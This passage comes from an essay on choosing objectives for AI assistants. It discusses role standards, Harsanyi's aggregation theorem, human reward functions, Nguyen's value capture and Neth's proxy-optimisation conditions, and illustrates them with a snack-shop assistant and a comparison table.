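A general-purpose assistant needs a different standard, and one proposal bases it on the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant wouldn't assume that it knew what a person wanted, or that her wishes in one situation applied in another. If she faced a hard choice, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option was best. It would give weight to her deeper values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them. It would also consider other people, and might refuse to help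 her harm them.

Their reasons for negotiating the standards come partly from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences fit a utility function $U_i$, that the system's preferences fit one too, and that the system prefers any option that everyone prefers. If they all share the same beliefs, the system's utility must be a weighted sum,

$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n.$$

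This seems to support adding up everyone's preferences, which is difficult for two reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a person's values always fit a single scale, and they note that comparing utility between people requires a further moral judgement. The preferences developers collect may also be the wrong ones to add up. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that could reproduce copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show that the model should do so. One alternative is to give copyright holders a veto.

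Two papers develop the approach. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference data reflect the time they were collected, while users and the world keep changing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that standards for a role may sometimes override preferences to better support people's relationships and institutions.

A role doesn't come with agreed standards. People expect different things of a salesperson and a dietitian, and a shop can describe its assistant as whichever is more profitable. Negotiating the standards would help customers only if someone represented them in the negotiation. But standards are easier to check than idealised preferences. An outsider can check whether an assistant disclosed a commission or respected a request without knowing what the customer would want if she were perfectly wise.

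### Human reward as a target

Butlin considers a target closer to what evolution originally produced, the human reward function. He describes this as a person's innate disposition to treat some things as good and others as bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some social contact count as good, while injury and illness count as bad. People learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends because of how these relate to the innate rewards.

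Such a function has some appeal as a target because it describes a person's most fundamental values, which depend less on her circumstances than her learned tastes do. A life full of reward would seem to include good food, good relationships and little physical suffering. Knowledge and achievement seem most likely to be missing, but some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, such a life would include knowledge and skill too.

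Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. The brain generates its own reward signals, so on one interpretation electrical stimulation could produce a life of very high reward. If reward is simply pleasure, a life in Nozick's experience machine would also have high reward. Finally, people may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or the framework may describe people poorly. In either case, there is no single function to serve.

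The first of these seems the most serious when designing a system that optimises hard. Addictive drugs already show how far high reward can be from a good life.

### When people adopt the measure as their own

Each of these targets needs some measure, and the people being measured may start to care about the measure itself. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on holiday who turned down the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich or still developing values meets a simplified version of them, and that version, unchanged, comes to dominate her decisions.

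Someone who counts her steps for a few months and then asks whether she feels healthier isn't captured, because she still uses the count to serve another goal. Nguyen contrasts her with many prospective law students in the United States. Before a magazine began ranking law schools, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, since the schools pursued different missions. Afterwards, most seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them.

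He finds it hard to say exactly what is wrong with capture. He is undecided about whether it violates autonomy, because people get most of their values from others anyway and buy Fitbits willingly. His main objection is that ready-made values don't fit. When he took up rock climbing and tried to master ever harder climbs, he was miserable. He began to look for elegant climbs instead, and flourished. Someone captured by the difficulty scale wouldn't have made that change.

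In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but asks for a clearer account of what goes wrong. He looks for conditions under which maximising a proxy makes things worse.

He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which full optimisation drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. He rejects their main condition for unlimited losses, partly because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two others:

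- Minimal Balance holds when every best achievable outcome keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best outcome.
- Actual Balance holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every achievable outcome that reduces it to its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

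In his example, the value of the world is happiness $x$ plus beauty $y$, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 in a world that starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 in a world that starts with 2 of each. Minimal Balance holds in both worlds, but Actual Balance holds only in the first. The same proxy can therefore harm people who already have a balanced life and help people who have little of anything.

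Neth also calculates that, in the example of the 90 units, maximising sales produces about 13.8 fewer units of wellbeing than the best achievable outcome. It would be worth giving up to that much wellbeing to find out what is good for the person and pursue it directly.

His results concern the long run, so they don't show when to stop. He would stop and look for a better proxy once things start getting worse. That requires knowing only the direction of change, though even this is hard to judge when harm appears late or has another cause.

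Neth presents his account as vindicating Nguyen's suspicion, and it explains why the couple's holiday went badly by the standard of everything they once cared about. But his model keeps true value fixed. If the couple stop caring about opera, they may no longer notice any loss. Nguyen's argument covers that case better because it concerns how people come to have values that suit them.

### What the shopping assistant would do

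A month ago, a customer asked the snack shop's assistant to help her eat less sugar. At ten tonight, she asks it for five bars. For each objective, the table shows what the assistant would do and what it would have to measure.

| Objective | What the assistant would do | What it would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary fitness | Sell or refuse, whichever leads to more descendants | Her children and grandchildren, over decades |
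| Evolved values | Weigh her taste for sugar against her aversion to illness, then ask what she would want on reflection | Which preferences evolved, and where modern life misleads them |
| Pleasure | Sell if enjoyment outweighs later discomfort | Her feelings over time, with and without the bars |
| Satisfied desires | Compare tonight's craving with last month's wish | The strength and persistence of both |
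| A list of goods | Sell unless the bars cost her more important goods | Her friendships, achievements and so on |
| Actual choices | Sell the bars | Purchases |
| Opportunity | Sell the bars, and keep the alternatives easy to find | The options open to her and their prices |
| Informed preference | Tell her the sugar content, then sell if she would still want them | What well-informed customers like her choose |
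| Standards for its role | Mention her earlier request, then respect her answer | Whether it kept to the agreed standard |
| Human reward | Offer whatever best satisfies her innate dispositions | Her reward function, if she has one |
| A proxy with a stopping rule | Promote bars until customers start to do worse | Whether customers' lives are improving |

Most of these objectives could be compatible with the sale, so they differ more on what should happen before it. Hardly any would justify hiding the sugar content. A shop could defend doing so only by treating every purchase as proof of what the customer wants, no matter what led her to buy.

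The right objective may also depend on how much power a system has. Dale and Saad suggest that there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only her. They reject this for a system that could shape humanity's future. Recommending five snack bars to one person is relatively harmless, but a shop's assistant may make the same recommendation to millions of people, and a small bias could then change what a whole country eats.

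The shop already records purchases but has little or no data on most of the other things in the table. The assistant can, however, ask the customer whether she still wants help eating less sugar. Unlike the purchase alone, her answer can distinguish a customer who has changed her mind from one who forgot her request or is struggling to keep to it. It won't measure her wellbeing or reveal what she would want if she were wiser.
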